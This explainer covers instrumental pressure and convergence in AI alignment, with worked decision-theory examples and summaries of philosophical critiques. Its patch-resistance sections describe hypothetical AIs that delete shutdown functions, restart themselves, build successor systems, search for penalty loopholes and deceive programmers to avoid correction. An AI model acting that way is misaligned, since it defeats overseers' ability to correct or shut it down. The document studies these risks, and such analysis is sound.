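# Instrumental pressure: how goals pull consequentialist agents toward strategies

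## What instrumental pressure means

Instrumental pressure is a concept from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems whose goals and behaviour suit the people they affect. It is the advantage a strategy has for a goal-directed agent because the strategy would help the agent reach its goal. This advantage can exist even when something else stops the agent from using the strategy. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and its designers have added a strong aversion to theft. The aversion may keep the machine from ever touching the cars in the street, but the steel in those cars would be just as useful for making paperclips.

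The term comes from *Instrumental pressure*, a short article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Arbital. Yudkowsky wrote roughly a quarter of a million words for the site, most of them on alignment. Arbital's founders planned it as a successor to Wikipedia, but the project ended in 2017. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong moved the public articles to its own site in February 2025. *Instrumental pressure* was last edited in December 2015, so it predates the chatbots and AI agents of the 2020s. Its examples concern idealised agents that calculate perfectly.

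### Some decision theory

A consequentialist agent, in the sense used here, picks an action because it predicts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. The term does not refer to the moral theory of the same name. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* lists what this kind of choice requires, using the example of a paperclip maximizer that could improve its own intelligence. The agent must be able to forecast what happens if it improves itself and what happens if it does not, predict more paperclips if it does, rank outcomes by their number of paperclips, and act on the better forecast. If any of these is missing, there is no reason to expect the agent to improve itself. An agent can also be consequentialist in only one domain, as a chess program that searches many moves ahead is only about the chessboard.

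Since forecasts are uncertain, a bare ranking of outcomes will not do. The agent needs some measure of how much better one outcome is than another. A utility function provides it: a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

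According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is that agents should choose the action with the highest expected utility, though it has serious rivals. The unit of utility, which alignment writers call a utilon, is arbitrary. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) explains that doubling every number in a utility function changes no choices, so only the proportions between the numbers matter. A designer can also add a penalty term, which is a negative number for a specified kind of outcome, such as one in which the agent has killed somebody.

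Agents value some things for themselves (terminal values) and others only as means (instrumental values). Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants both to save her life and to give her penicillin, but her survival is a terminal value and the penicillin is an instrumental one. If her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, then giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The utility function doesn't include penicillin, which has value only because it makes her more likely to survive. If the man came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, he would try to keep it away from her, without caring about her any less.

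### The definition

In Yudkowsky's definition, a consequentialist agent with a goal G faces instrumental pressure to bring about an event E if, other things equal and absent defeaters, it will want E in order to achieve G. A defeater is a consideration strong enough to turn the agent against E even though E would help achieve G.

This wording is awkward because it describes the pressure by what the agent would want if nothing stood in the way, while the concept is useful in cases where something does. Yudkowsky's more exact version avoids this problem by using numbers. It needs a utility function and a causal model, which is the agent's picture of which events cause which others. The pressure is the increase in a strategy's expected utility that comes from its serving the goal. One way to measure it is to compute the strategy's expected utility, delete the causal model's path from the strategy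 to the goal, compute the expected utility again, and subtract the second result from the first. For the penicillin, the answer is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

So "pressure" is a metaphor for how options rank. It doesn't imply a feeling, and an agent can turn down a useful strategy without resisting any urge. It also doesn't imply a separate drive. Airplane passengers buy tickets because they want to be somewhere else. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* makes fun of someone who notices that nobody boards without a ticket and concludes that passengers must have a ticket-buying drive. A paperclip maximizer likewise gathers metal to make paperclips. If it also valued metal for its own sake, it might hoard metal that it could have turned into paperclips.

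*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), a paper on language models, uses the similar phrase "agentic pressure" for a tension that builds up during a task as the feasible options shrink and the consequences of failure grow. Neither agentic pressure nor instrumental pressure is a psychological state. Instrumental pressure requires only a goal and a strategy that would serve it, so even an agent with plenty of time and many good options is under it.

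An action can serve a goal without being the one the agent chooses. In another of Arbital's examples, a $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a formal test that takes such alternatives into account. It compares two policies that start from the same history, differ in one action and then continue by the same rule. The agent's criterion favours the action whose policy has the higher expected value after all drawbacks are counted. This net comparison predicts which of the two the agent prefers. Yudkowsky's pressure is the gross benefit, before any drawbacks are subtracted. On its own it is a poor guide to what the agent will do today, but it helps in working out what the agent would do if the drawbacks changed.

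### The paperclip example

Yudkowsky calls his paperclip maximizer Clippy, and he calls a version with a penalty term for killing humans Clippy+. Each paperclip is worth 1 unit of utility, and killing a human carries a penalty of 1,000,000. Clippy+ can disassemble a human into 1,000 paperclips with certainty, for a net value of 1,000 − 1,000,000 = −999,000. Leaving the human alone is worth 0, so Clippy+ does that instead.

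If the human's atoms had been useless for paperclips, disassembly would have come to −1,000,000. The pressure is the difference of 1,000 between that total and the actual one, and the penalty has no effect on it. This difference is small next to a million, and it makes practically no difference to the agent's choice as long as killing is the only way to get the atoms.

Now suppose there is a way to turn a human into paperclips that does not count as killing, though it is wasteful and yields only 900. An invented agent, the scrap maker, has the same penalty term as Clippy+ but counts only paperclips made from scrap steel, so the human's atoms are worth nothing to it.

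| Option | Value to Clippy+ | Value to the scrap maker |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 0 | 0 |
| Disassemble the human by killing | −999,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Use the method that avoids the penalty | 900 | 0 |

The agents behave identically while only the options in the top two rows exist. When the third option appears, Clippy+ takes it at once. The scrap maker gains nothing from it and won't use it if it requires any effort. Clippy+ was already under pressure that a stronger consideration outweighed, while the scrap maker was under none. Their past behavior doesn't reveal this difference, because it lies in what each would do with an option it has not yet had.

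However, Clippy+ uses the new method only if it is almost certain that the penalty doesn't apply. If it assigns probability p to the method counting as killing, the expected value is 900 − 1,000,000p, which is positive only when p is below 0.0009. Even a one-in-a-thousand doubt is enough to deter it. A very large penalty can therefore deter an agent that is unsure what the penalty covers, but the size of the penalty makes no difference if the agent knows that the method falls outside it.

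The distinction affects what designers should aim for. Arbital's *Averting instrumental pressures* expresses hope for a general method by which a dangerous pressure, such as the pressure to avoid shutdown, would "just not materialize". Such a method would turn Clippy+ into something like the scrap maker, which raising the penalty from one million to ten million would not do.

### Pressure on the search itself

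So far, the agent has come across the 900-paperclip method without searching for it. An agent that also chooses its thoughts by their expected consequences, which Yudkowsky calls a reflective agent, has a reason to search for it.

There is a standard way to put a price on thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991 that an agent should weigh each possible computation by the improvement it expects in its later choices, minus what the computation costs in time or energy. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) states the resulting rule: carry out the computation with the highest net value, and when none has a positive value, stop thinking and act. If Clippy+ looks for a way around the penalty and fails, it can still leave the human alone, so failure loses it only the cost of looking. The search is worthwhile whenever

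chance of success × 900 > cost of the search

As an invented example, say the search uses computing time worth 10 paperclips and has a 5 percent chance of success. The expected gain is 0.05 × 900 = 45 paperclips, which leaves 35 after subtracting the computing time, so Clippy+ searches. At a 1 percent chance, the expected gain is only 9, so it doesn't. These figures are for a single human. If one successful search gave a method that worked on a thousand people, the expected gain at 1 percent would be 9,000 for the same computing time. A low chance of success is therefore not much protection when the agent can reuse the result many times.

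Penalising the search for ways to evade penalties can stop the search, but it leaves the incentive behind it. In the case of the single human and the 5 percent chance, a penalty of 5,000 brings the value of searching to 45 − 10 − 5,000 = −4,965, so Clippy+ doesn't search. The 45 is still in the sum, though, just as the 1,000 was still in the sum for killing, so Clippy+ still has an incentive to get the same result by a method that doesn't count as a search. Yudkowsky suggests that the agent might construct an outside calculator. If building one lowered the total by the equivalent of 20 paperclips, gave the same 5 percent chance and escaped the new penalty, it would be worth 45 − 20 = 25, and Clippy+ would build it. A third penalty, on calculators, would again leave the 45 in place.

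### Where the concept may not apply

All these sums assume that the agent decides what to think about by comparing expected utilities. Yudkowsky points out that an AI might not work this way throughout. A fixed rule might select the questions it considers and leave out every strategy for evading a penalty. The system would then never assign an expected utility to looking for such a strategy, so the 45 would not appear in any sum. He grants that such a system may have no good analogue of a pressure to search. With a penalty alone, however large, the system would still calculate whether the search was worthwhile.

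Such a rule is easier to describe than to build. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* considers an AI that does not think about its own shutdown button because its designers left that subject off the list of permitted ones. But since the button exists, an AI that searches for the best explanation of what it observes will tend to arrive at a model that includes the button, whatever the list contains. In a clever enough system, a general search for ways to fetch coffee will also, by default, include a search for ways to avoid being shut down before the coffee arrives. The rule would have to govern the smaller searches that a permitted search starts, and *Non-adversarial principle* treats how to do that as an open question.

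Yudkowsky warns that instrumental pressures may arise even in systems that do not look explicitly consequentialist. He does not say how, but *Consequentialist cognition* describes a plausible route. A program that has learned the video game Pong by reinforcement, repeating whatever won points before, may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves. It still makes its moves, in a sense, because they win. *Instrumental convergence* applies the same idea to computing power. If programmers give a system more computing power and it then does better at its task, training will strengthen whatever behaviour accompanied the increase. The system can end up acting as though it sought computing power without ever comparing expected utilities.

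An important difference from the original is that this analogue depends on what has worked in the past. Natural selection, Arbital's other example of a process that mimics planning without doing any, did not immediately adjust when humans began to use birth control. A system shaped only by past rewards would be under no pressure toward a 900-paperclip method it had never tried, whereas Clippy+ can evaluate a method it has only imagined. But if such a system happened to try the method once in training and was rewarded for the paperclips, training would make it more likely to use the method again.

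## Why different goals favour the same strategies

The calculations so far are for an agent that wants paperclips, which nobody is trying to build. They matter more if agents with quite different goals would need the same things. For years before Yudkowsky wrote about instrumental pressure, writers on AI risk argued that such agents would.

### From drives to convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their utility functions against changes, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". His later *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) defines drives as tendencies that an agent will act on unless something contradicts them.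 Under the first definition, a countermeasure makes the drive disappear. The second is much closer to pressure, because it allows a drive to persist in an agent that doesn't act on it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, we can't tell what an AI wants from how intelligent it is. Bostrom thought we might still predict some of its behaviour, because certain things would improve the chances of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed five: survival, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. His example was filing a tax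 return, which serves most people's goals, though we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

### What counts as convergent

Arbital's page on instrumental convergence begins with an explorer who finds a machine with giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The explorer doesn't know what the machine makes, but can still guess that intelligent beings built it, because moving energy efficiently would help with many different projects.

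The definition generalises this guess. A class of policies X is a convergent instrumental strategy if, for most simply describable goals, the best policy falls in X. A rough formal version uses all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language that could serve as utility functions. These must be quick to compute, and regular enough that an agent could search for good policies. X is convergent if, for at least 90 percent of these functions, the best policy an agent could find seems likely to lie in X. The 90 percent threshold is arbitrary, and applying the test requires judgement because nobody could work out all those policies.

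Arbital gives a sufficient condition for resource-seeking: for every plan, another plan uses one more joule of energy and has a higher expected utility. When this holds, a plan that leaves reachable energy unused can't be the best. The goals of making paperclips and making diamonds clearly meet the condition, because more energy makes more of either. A less obvious case is an agent that only wants to keep one button pressed for as long as possible. If its plan succeeds with probability 0.999, it could raise that to 0.9999 with stronger fortresses and larger energy stores, even if they used up another star.

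Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them to be surer that it had succeeded. Each count is worth less than the one before, but the agent will continue if it has nothing better to do with the resources. A modest-sounding goal is therefore not enough to stop an agent from having a use for more resources. Arbital's exception is an agent that is penalised for its impact on the world and also has a goal it can satisfy with limited effort in a limited region.

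The agent need not value resources for themselves, just as airplane passengers don't need a drive to buy tickets. The convergence claim is only that the policy with the highest expected utility will usually lie in X. X need not appear in the utility function, so the agent will abandon X when it stops helping. A strong chess program often seems protective of its pawns, but it will sacrifice one when that makes checkmate more likely.

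### Convergent pressure and convergent choice

"Different goals favour the same strategies" can mean two things. Convergent pressure is the claim that most goals would raise the expected utility of a strategy X, and convergent choice is the claim that most goals would make X the best option.

Arbital's example of two plane tickets, one for $20,000 and one for $400, shows that many goals can create pressure toward a strategy without making it the best choice. Suppose that being in San Francisco is worth $50,000 to a traveller (an invented figure). Either ticket would lose $50,000 in value if it stopped getting the traveller there, so the pressure toward both is the same. After subtracting the price, the expensive ticket is worth $30,000 and the cheap one $49,600, so both are better than staying at home. Nearly every reason for going to San Francisco creates pressure toward the $20,000 ticket,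 even though the $400 ticket is almost always the better one to buy.

It is therefore easy for a strategy to have convergent pressure behind it, and benign strategies have it too. Trading with people and respecting their property would get a paperclip maximizer more paperclips than doing nothing. Arbital does not call this convergent, because a superintelligence that nobody could stop might make 10^55 paperclips by taking all the matter within reach. By the same standard, Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* lists keeping humans alive as trading partners among the strategies that are not plausibly convergent. There is pressure toward both trade and conquest, and the danger depends on which is stronger.

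How broadly a strategy is described also matters. "Acquire resources" is so broad that it is hard to imagine a better plan that doesn't involve it, whereas "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is probably worse than some other method. A narrow strategy can still set a minimum for how well an agent will do, since a competent agent should do at least as well as the best plan anyone else can think of.

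Agents with different goals can also choose the same kind of policy without any instrumental pressure toward it. For example, nearly every large project gives off waste heat, so the best policies for most goals would produce it, even though the heat serves none of those goals.

Arbital's page does not settle whether its claim is about pressure or decisions. It ends with an unfinished to-do list for its editors, which includes distinguishing that the proposition is "convergent pressure, not convergent decision". Taken literally, this note contradicts the rest of the page. The definition concerns best policies, and the best policy is the one an ideal agent chooses. Arbital also uses the tickets to argue that being useful is not enough for convergence.

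They can be reconciled if the definition covers goals before any designer has modified them. Few short programs would happen to include a penalty for acquiring resources, so for most of those goals nothing outweighs the pressure, and the agent acts on it. Clippy+ is a special case in which the pressure remains but the penalty for killing outweighs it. This fits Arbital's caveat that convergence holds by default, unless something averts it. The 90 percent test therefore predicts little about an AI whose designers have added strong reasons against X.

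### Goals drawn at random

Philosophers have mostly challenged the claim that agents with different goals would choose the same strategies. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to the word "implying" in Bostrom's thesis, where Bostrom infers what agents are likely to pursue from what would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow won't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Saying that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources blurs the difference between resources being useful and being worth pursuing. Gallow finds it plausible that some items on Bostrom's list would be valuable to have, and concentrates on whether it would be rational to pursue them.

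Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. Her desires assign a number to each complete way the world could go. The draw favours no world over any other, and the numbers are independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world gives no information about how much she likes the rest. Gallow counts a choice as convergent, in a deliberately weak sense, if Sia is more likely to make it than if all her options were equally likely.

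For any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, though, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's top choice, and Gallow finds three such biases.

The first favours acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible outcomes averages over worlds Sia likes and worlds she dislikes, so it tends to fall near the middle, whereas the expected utility of an act with one certain outcome is just the utility of that outcome. If the random values follow the same bell curve for every world, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. This square root is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a fifty-fifty gamble and 0.32 for ten equally likely outcomes. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst.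 The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing them are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. Keeping them lets her choose the better of two worlds, judged by her current desires, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of all three worlds are drawn from the same distribution, keeping her desires has a two-thirds chance of leading to the best one.

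The remaining bias, toward options that leave more choices for later, works in much the same way. If Sia can either take today's prize or wait and choose from four others, today's prize is her favourite only one time in five.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. If Sia enhances her own mind, she may even leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. Favouring further choices also doesn't always mean favouring survival. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, so if she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play.

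One objection is that none of Gallow's models contains an action like those on Bostrom's list, such as building a better tool and using it later. Suppose there are ten possible results, and Sia can reach two of them without a tool and the other eight only after making one. Any two results are equally likely to be the one she prefers, just as Gallow proves. But if making the tool takes no time or resources and is certain to work, she needs it to reach her favourite result eight times out of ten. Comparing complete plans in pairs can miss a first step that most of the best plans share. The bias toward more choices that Gallow identifies does cover this example. But real tools and technologies take time and resources and have uncertain effects, which makes Sia less likely to pursue them, and Gallow's results don't show whether this outweighs the bias.

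The random draw is also very different from Arbital's. Among Gallow's desires, knowing the value of a world with a million paperclips doesn't help predict the value of an otherwise identical world with a million and one. Arbital's test excludes utility functions that irregular. Gallow therefore shows that convergence depends on an assumption about which goals agents have, without refuting convergence for simple goals. His argument leaves convergent pressure largely intact, though he points out that such pressure can establish little. Nobody expects a superintelligent AI to hoard birthday candles, yet if having them has no downside, they are useful in the same trivial sense that power is on some definitions.

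Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the thesis. Tarsney treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every distribution that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival usually increases power on this account, because a dead agent has only one distribution left, and a living agent could usually bring about the same one by doing nothing. Tarsney is more tentative about resources, since few of them help with every goal.

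Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no power ranking that compares every pair of positions can be convergent. Tarsney compares the power to rule out one outcome, which leaves the others equally likely, with the power to make one outcome more likely than the rest. With four outcomes, the second power gives the chosen outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth, while a hard-to-please agent assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three. The "neither power" column, in which all four outcomes are equally likely, is an addition to Tarsney's example.

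| Agent | Neither power | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Both agents gain from either power, as would any agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes, so pressure toward both kinds of power converges completely here. If the agents can have only one, they choose differently because their goals differ.

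Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but may be of little use for predicting what agents will do when their goals are unknown. The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal makes such power attractive, unless the agent's prospects without it are already very good or the attempt to gain it has serious downsides. In a world where many powerful agents limit each other's power, as people do now, the thesis would be much less useful for predicting what an AI will do.

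### How much power

Even an agent that seeks power may not seek a dangerous amount. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the instrumental convergence thesis into three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that its defenders mostly argue for something weaker. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, so in this report's terms he is under pressure to rob a bank. But he would not do it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people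 and the rule of law.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem about an agent that moves among a finite set of states, each with a reward. They showed that if one move leads to a region with more options than another move does, the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal under most rearrangements of the same rewards among the states. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

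Thorstad first objects that this result is about avoiding shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would also seize resources at others' expense. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours going there, which would give designers an easy way to make AI systems safe. A clever agent might instead see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

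This is a good objection to counting states, but it doesn't affect a simpler argument. A paperclip maximizer can't make paperclips while it is off or in Dreamland, so it still has a reason to avoid both.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged rewards have little to do with how an agent gets its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but given how people acquire their values, that doesn't make it a matter of luck that he isn't one. Likewise, it may not be luck that an AI has reasonable values if it learned them from reasonable training. The objection applies to claims about pressure as well as choice whenever the evidence is a count of possible goals. Arbital accepts the basic point that if you treasure a particular oak tree, it makes no difference that most other utility functions would have you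 cut it down for wood. But anyone who knows a particular agent's goal can work out the pressure on that agent directly, without counting possible goals, as with Thorstad and the bank.

When nobody has written down an AI system's goals, researchers can look for instrumental pressure only by observing what the system does. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of language models, treats convergence as a conditional thesis and concludes that the philosophers' critiques "do not dissolve the safety concern" but change what the evidence has to show. Its test has six kinds of task based on the classic drives. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1 for signs of convergent reasoning, with 0.5 as the cut-off. Because the scores measure only what a model wrote, a low score, like Clippy+'s record of leaving people alone, could mean that there was no pressure or that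 something outweighed it.

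## The case that patches leave the pressure in place

A patch is a fix aimed at one harmful behaviour that programmers have observed or foreseen in an AI pursuing its goal, such as a penalty term or a rule that removes the option. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that patches are the wrong tool for controlling a capable consequentialist agent. A patch closes off one way of gaining from harm, but the agent has as much reason as before to use any other.

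### The next-best option

After a patch, the agent still picks the remaining option with the highest expected utility. An option usually serves a goal because of certain features, and other options with the same features will serve it nearly as well. The agent's new choice may therefore be very similar to its old one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* is named after this outcome, in which the agent picks the unblocked option most similar to the blocked one.

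Suppose an agent has four plans. A, B and C are variants of the same harmful scheme, and D is harmless. The agent later discovers another harmful variant, E. The values are invented.

| Banned so far | Agent's choice | Value to the agent | Loss from the latest ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A (harmful) | 1,000 | – |
| A | B (harmful) | 990 | 10 |
| A and B | C (harmful) | 985 | 5 |
| A, B and C | D (harmless) | 300 | 685 |
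| A, B and C, after the discovery of E | E (harmful) | 995 | – |

With each ban, the agent loses only the difference in value between the banned plan and the next one. It loses 15 in total from the bans on A and B, which prevent almost no harm. The ban on C seems to solve the problem, and the agent behaves well until more knowledge or computing power makes E available.

An effective ban on C also gives the agent much more reason to look for exceptions such as E. Finding E would have gained the agent only 10 while C was available, but it gains 695 once D is the best plan left.

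Penalties also fail if they are too small. If the programmers had put a penalty of 100 on each of A, B and C, the agent would have gone back to A, because 900 is still better than 300. Only a penalty above 700 makes D better than A.

In the table, several harmful plans are clustered near the top and a harmless one is far below. If D had been worth 995, the first ban would have been enough. The argument therefore assumes that, for real agents, harmful plans tend to have close substitutes and the best harmless plan is often much worse for the goal.

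### The shutdown button and the happiness drugs

Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes how this could happen with a shutdown button. Programmers write a shutdown function into an AI's code. Once the AI can modify itself, it deletes the function, because it will achieve more of its goal if nobody can switch it off. The programmers add a penalty of a million points for deleting the function or preventing it from working. The AI then leaves the function alone but writes another one that restarts the AI after the shutdown. The programmers add a million-point penalty for continuing to operate after a shutdown. The AI then builds a separate system that will pursue its goal while the AI itself is technically shut down.

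The original shutdown function fails because it is in the code but not in the utility function. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that a program searching for ways to make paperclips will remove a shutdown function if it can, when it correctly predicts that the function will reduce the number of paperclips. The penalties are part of the utility function, so the AI takes account of them, but they fail because each covers a particular way of staying active, while the goal only requires that something continue the work.

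In Arbital's other sequence, an AI with the goal of human happiness starts by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more intelligent, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise one plan after another, and it moves on to cocaine, a newly invented drug, a machine that administers heroin, paid human helpers and an advertising campaign. It then goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. Once it is too capable for anyone to edit, it thinks of altering people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

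The most misleading part of the story is the quiet period before the end, when the programmers would see a system that had stopped misbehaving and would be under commercial pressure to accept it. Arbital expects that anything people had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. But the story ends badly only because the AI also escapes correction. Arbital concedes that people might survive if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users, without deceiving them, and let them edit its goal, but adds that nobody should want to rely on this.

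### When to expect the problem

Arbital gives three preconditions. The system must search for options by some criterion, typically their consequences, so that whatever favoured the blocked option can also favour similar ones. The domain must be too rich for the programmers to be sure they have described all those similar options. The programmers must also lack a complete specification of what they value in that domain.

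Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that if a program is built to avoid the centre square, anyone can check the other eight and confirm that none of them plays almost the same strategic role. Chess is too complicated for people to identify all the good moves, but programmers can state exactly which final positions count as wins. A program that searches well for wins will avoid bad moves, so the programmers don't have to ban them one at a time. Arbital describes a hypothetical early chess program that searches poorly and, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board. If the programmers forbade this, it might move the queen to the left-hand edge for the same reason.

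Businesses often respond similarly when a government outlaws a profitable practice, replacing it with one that barely complies with the letter of the law. Arbital calls law-abiding humans a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, but the example shows that the mechanism can operate outside a thought experiment. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying on the same page, agrees that a system built from a fixed goal and a list of exceptions looks doomed, but thinks people are unlikely to build one.

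### Two sources of patch resistance

A problem is patch-resistant if it reappears in another form after most simple fixes. Such a problem may still be solvable. Arbital traces most alleged cases to convergent instrumental strategies or the complexity of human values.

The shutdown button is an example of convergence, so giving the AI a different goal would leave the programmers with the same problem. The instrumental pressure toward heroin, by contrast, depends on the AI's particular goal. Heroin produces the brain states that the AI is supposed to maximize, but a paperclip maximizer would have no comparable use for it. This problem comes from a mistake in the goal, since the programmers wanted something much more complicated than a pleasurable brain state.

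Arbital uses the word "poisonous" to show how a simple label can hide this complexity. People treat being poisonous as one idea, but the boundary between molecules that are safe to eat and those that aren't is extremely intricate. "Make people happy, but not in a bad way" sounds like a short instruction because "bad" is also a simple label for something complex. An AI that already understood and shared everything people mean by "bad" could follow the instruction, but for any other AI, each patch supplies only a small part of the missing information.

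In principle, a correct goal would remove the pressure toward heroin. If the goal is only roughly correct, the two sources make each other worse, because the programmers need to change the goal and an AI pursuing the current one has a reason to stop them.

Arbital compares patching with an episode from the history of AI. Researchers tried to express in formal logic that a ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has been an earthquake. They devised increasingly intricate systems to handle the exceptions. A causal model that treats burglars and earthquakes as possible causes of the alarm yields the right inferences without a special rule for each exception. A growing list of exceptions can therefore be a sign that the designers have missed the structure of the problem. Arbital expresses doubt that human values have a structure simple enough to capture in this way, but hope that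 some set of safety properties does.

### Eurisko and the naval wargame

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat reported in the early 1980s that his program Eurisko, which developed and tested its own rules of thumb, had designed winning fleets for a wargame called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Players spent a trillion imaginary credits on warships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers then changed the rules in ways that cancelled most of the fleet's unusual features, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

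One of the 1981 loopholes involved fuel tenders, the supply ships that every fleet had to keep away from the battle. Eurisko had a rule of thumb to consider what happens when one thing fills two roles, which led to the idea of using warships as tenders. A damaged ship at the front could then swap places with a fresh warship at the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, but players had used it only in desperation. The tournament directors changed the rules to slow these swaps. According to Lenat, the modifications "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't reduce the whole fleet's agility.

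Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that each ship in the game had about 50 parameters and that a fleet could contain up to 100 different ships. Winning was precisely defined, as in chess, but the rules didn't capture everything the organisers wanted from a battle. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect on the fighting.

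The case supports the argument only in part. Lenat reviewed Eurisko's work after every 12 hours or so of computing, removed rules of thumb he considered bad, and gave himself about 60 percent of the credit. He also set the program to work on the revised rules, so it wasn't evading a restriction on its own initiative. Nor was the next strategy always close to the last one. Most of the ships in the 1981 fleet were slow and heavily armoured, while most of those in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour. The rule changes made many specific designs useless, but Eurisko's more general rules of thumb, such as choosing nearly extreme designs, still worked. A search can therefore remain as effective after a rule change even when the next strategy it finds is quite different.

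### Truths and advantages

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that even if a patch holds, at least for a while, the design is still wrong. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it, change it or shut it down. They consider an AI whose programmers made a mistake in its utility function and may want to replace it. The AI does better by its current utility function if the programmers believe there was no mistake, so it has a reason to deceive them. If they penalise deception, it has a reason to search for a way around the penalty, as Clippy+ does. Even if this search will probably fail, the programmers have built a system that runs a search that would harm them if it succeeded.

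Soares and colleagues compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which no sensible designer would do. The analogy is a good argument against treating a penalty as a repair, but it leaves room for penalties as a backup, just as a well-designed toaster can still have a fuse.

Soares later gave a more general reason to expect patches to fail. If an AI could achieve its objectives better by deceiving its operators, that is a fact about the world and not about the AI. Under the numerical definition of instrumental pressure, a ban on deception leaves the causal path from deception to the goal unchanged. The programmers have three options: keep the AI from noticing the fact, keep it from taking advantage of the fact, or make the fact false, which Soares thinks is as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

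Soares compares keeping an AI from noticing an advantage to keeping it from learning that the Earth is round. Flat-earth writings might mislead a weak system. A stronger one will learn about shadows, maps and trigonometry, and can combine them as Eratosthenes did when he calculated the Earth's circumference from shadows in two Egyptian cities. The programmers can't catch the belief early and train it away, because the skills that lead to it are harmless and useful. If they block one route to the conclusion without crippling the system, it will find another.

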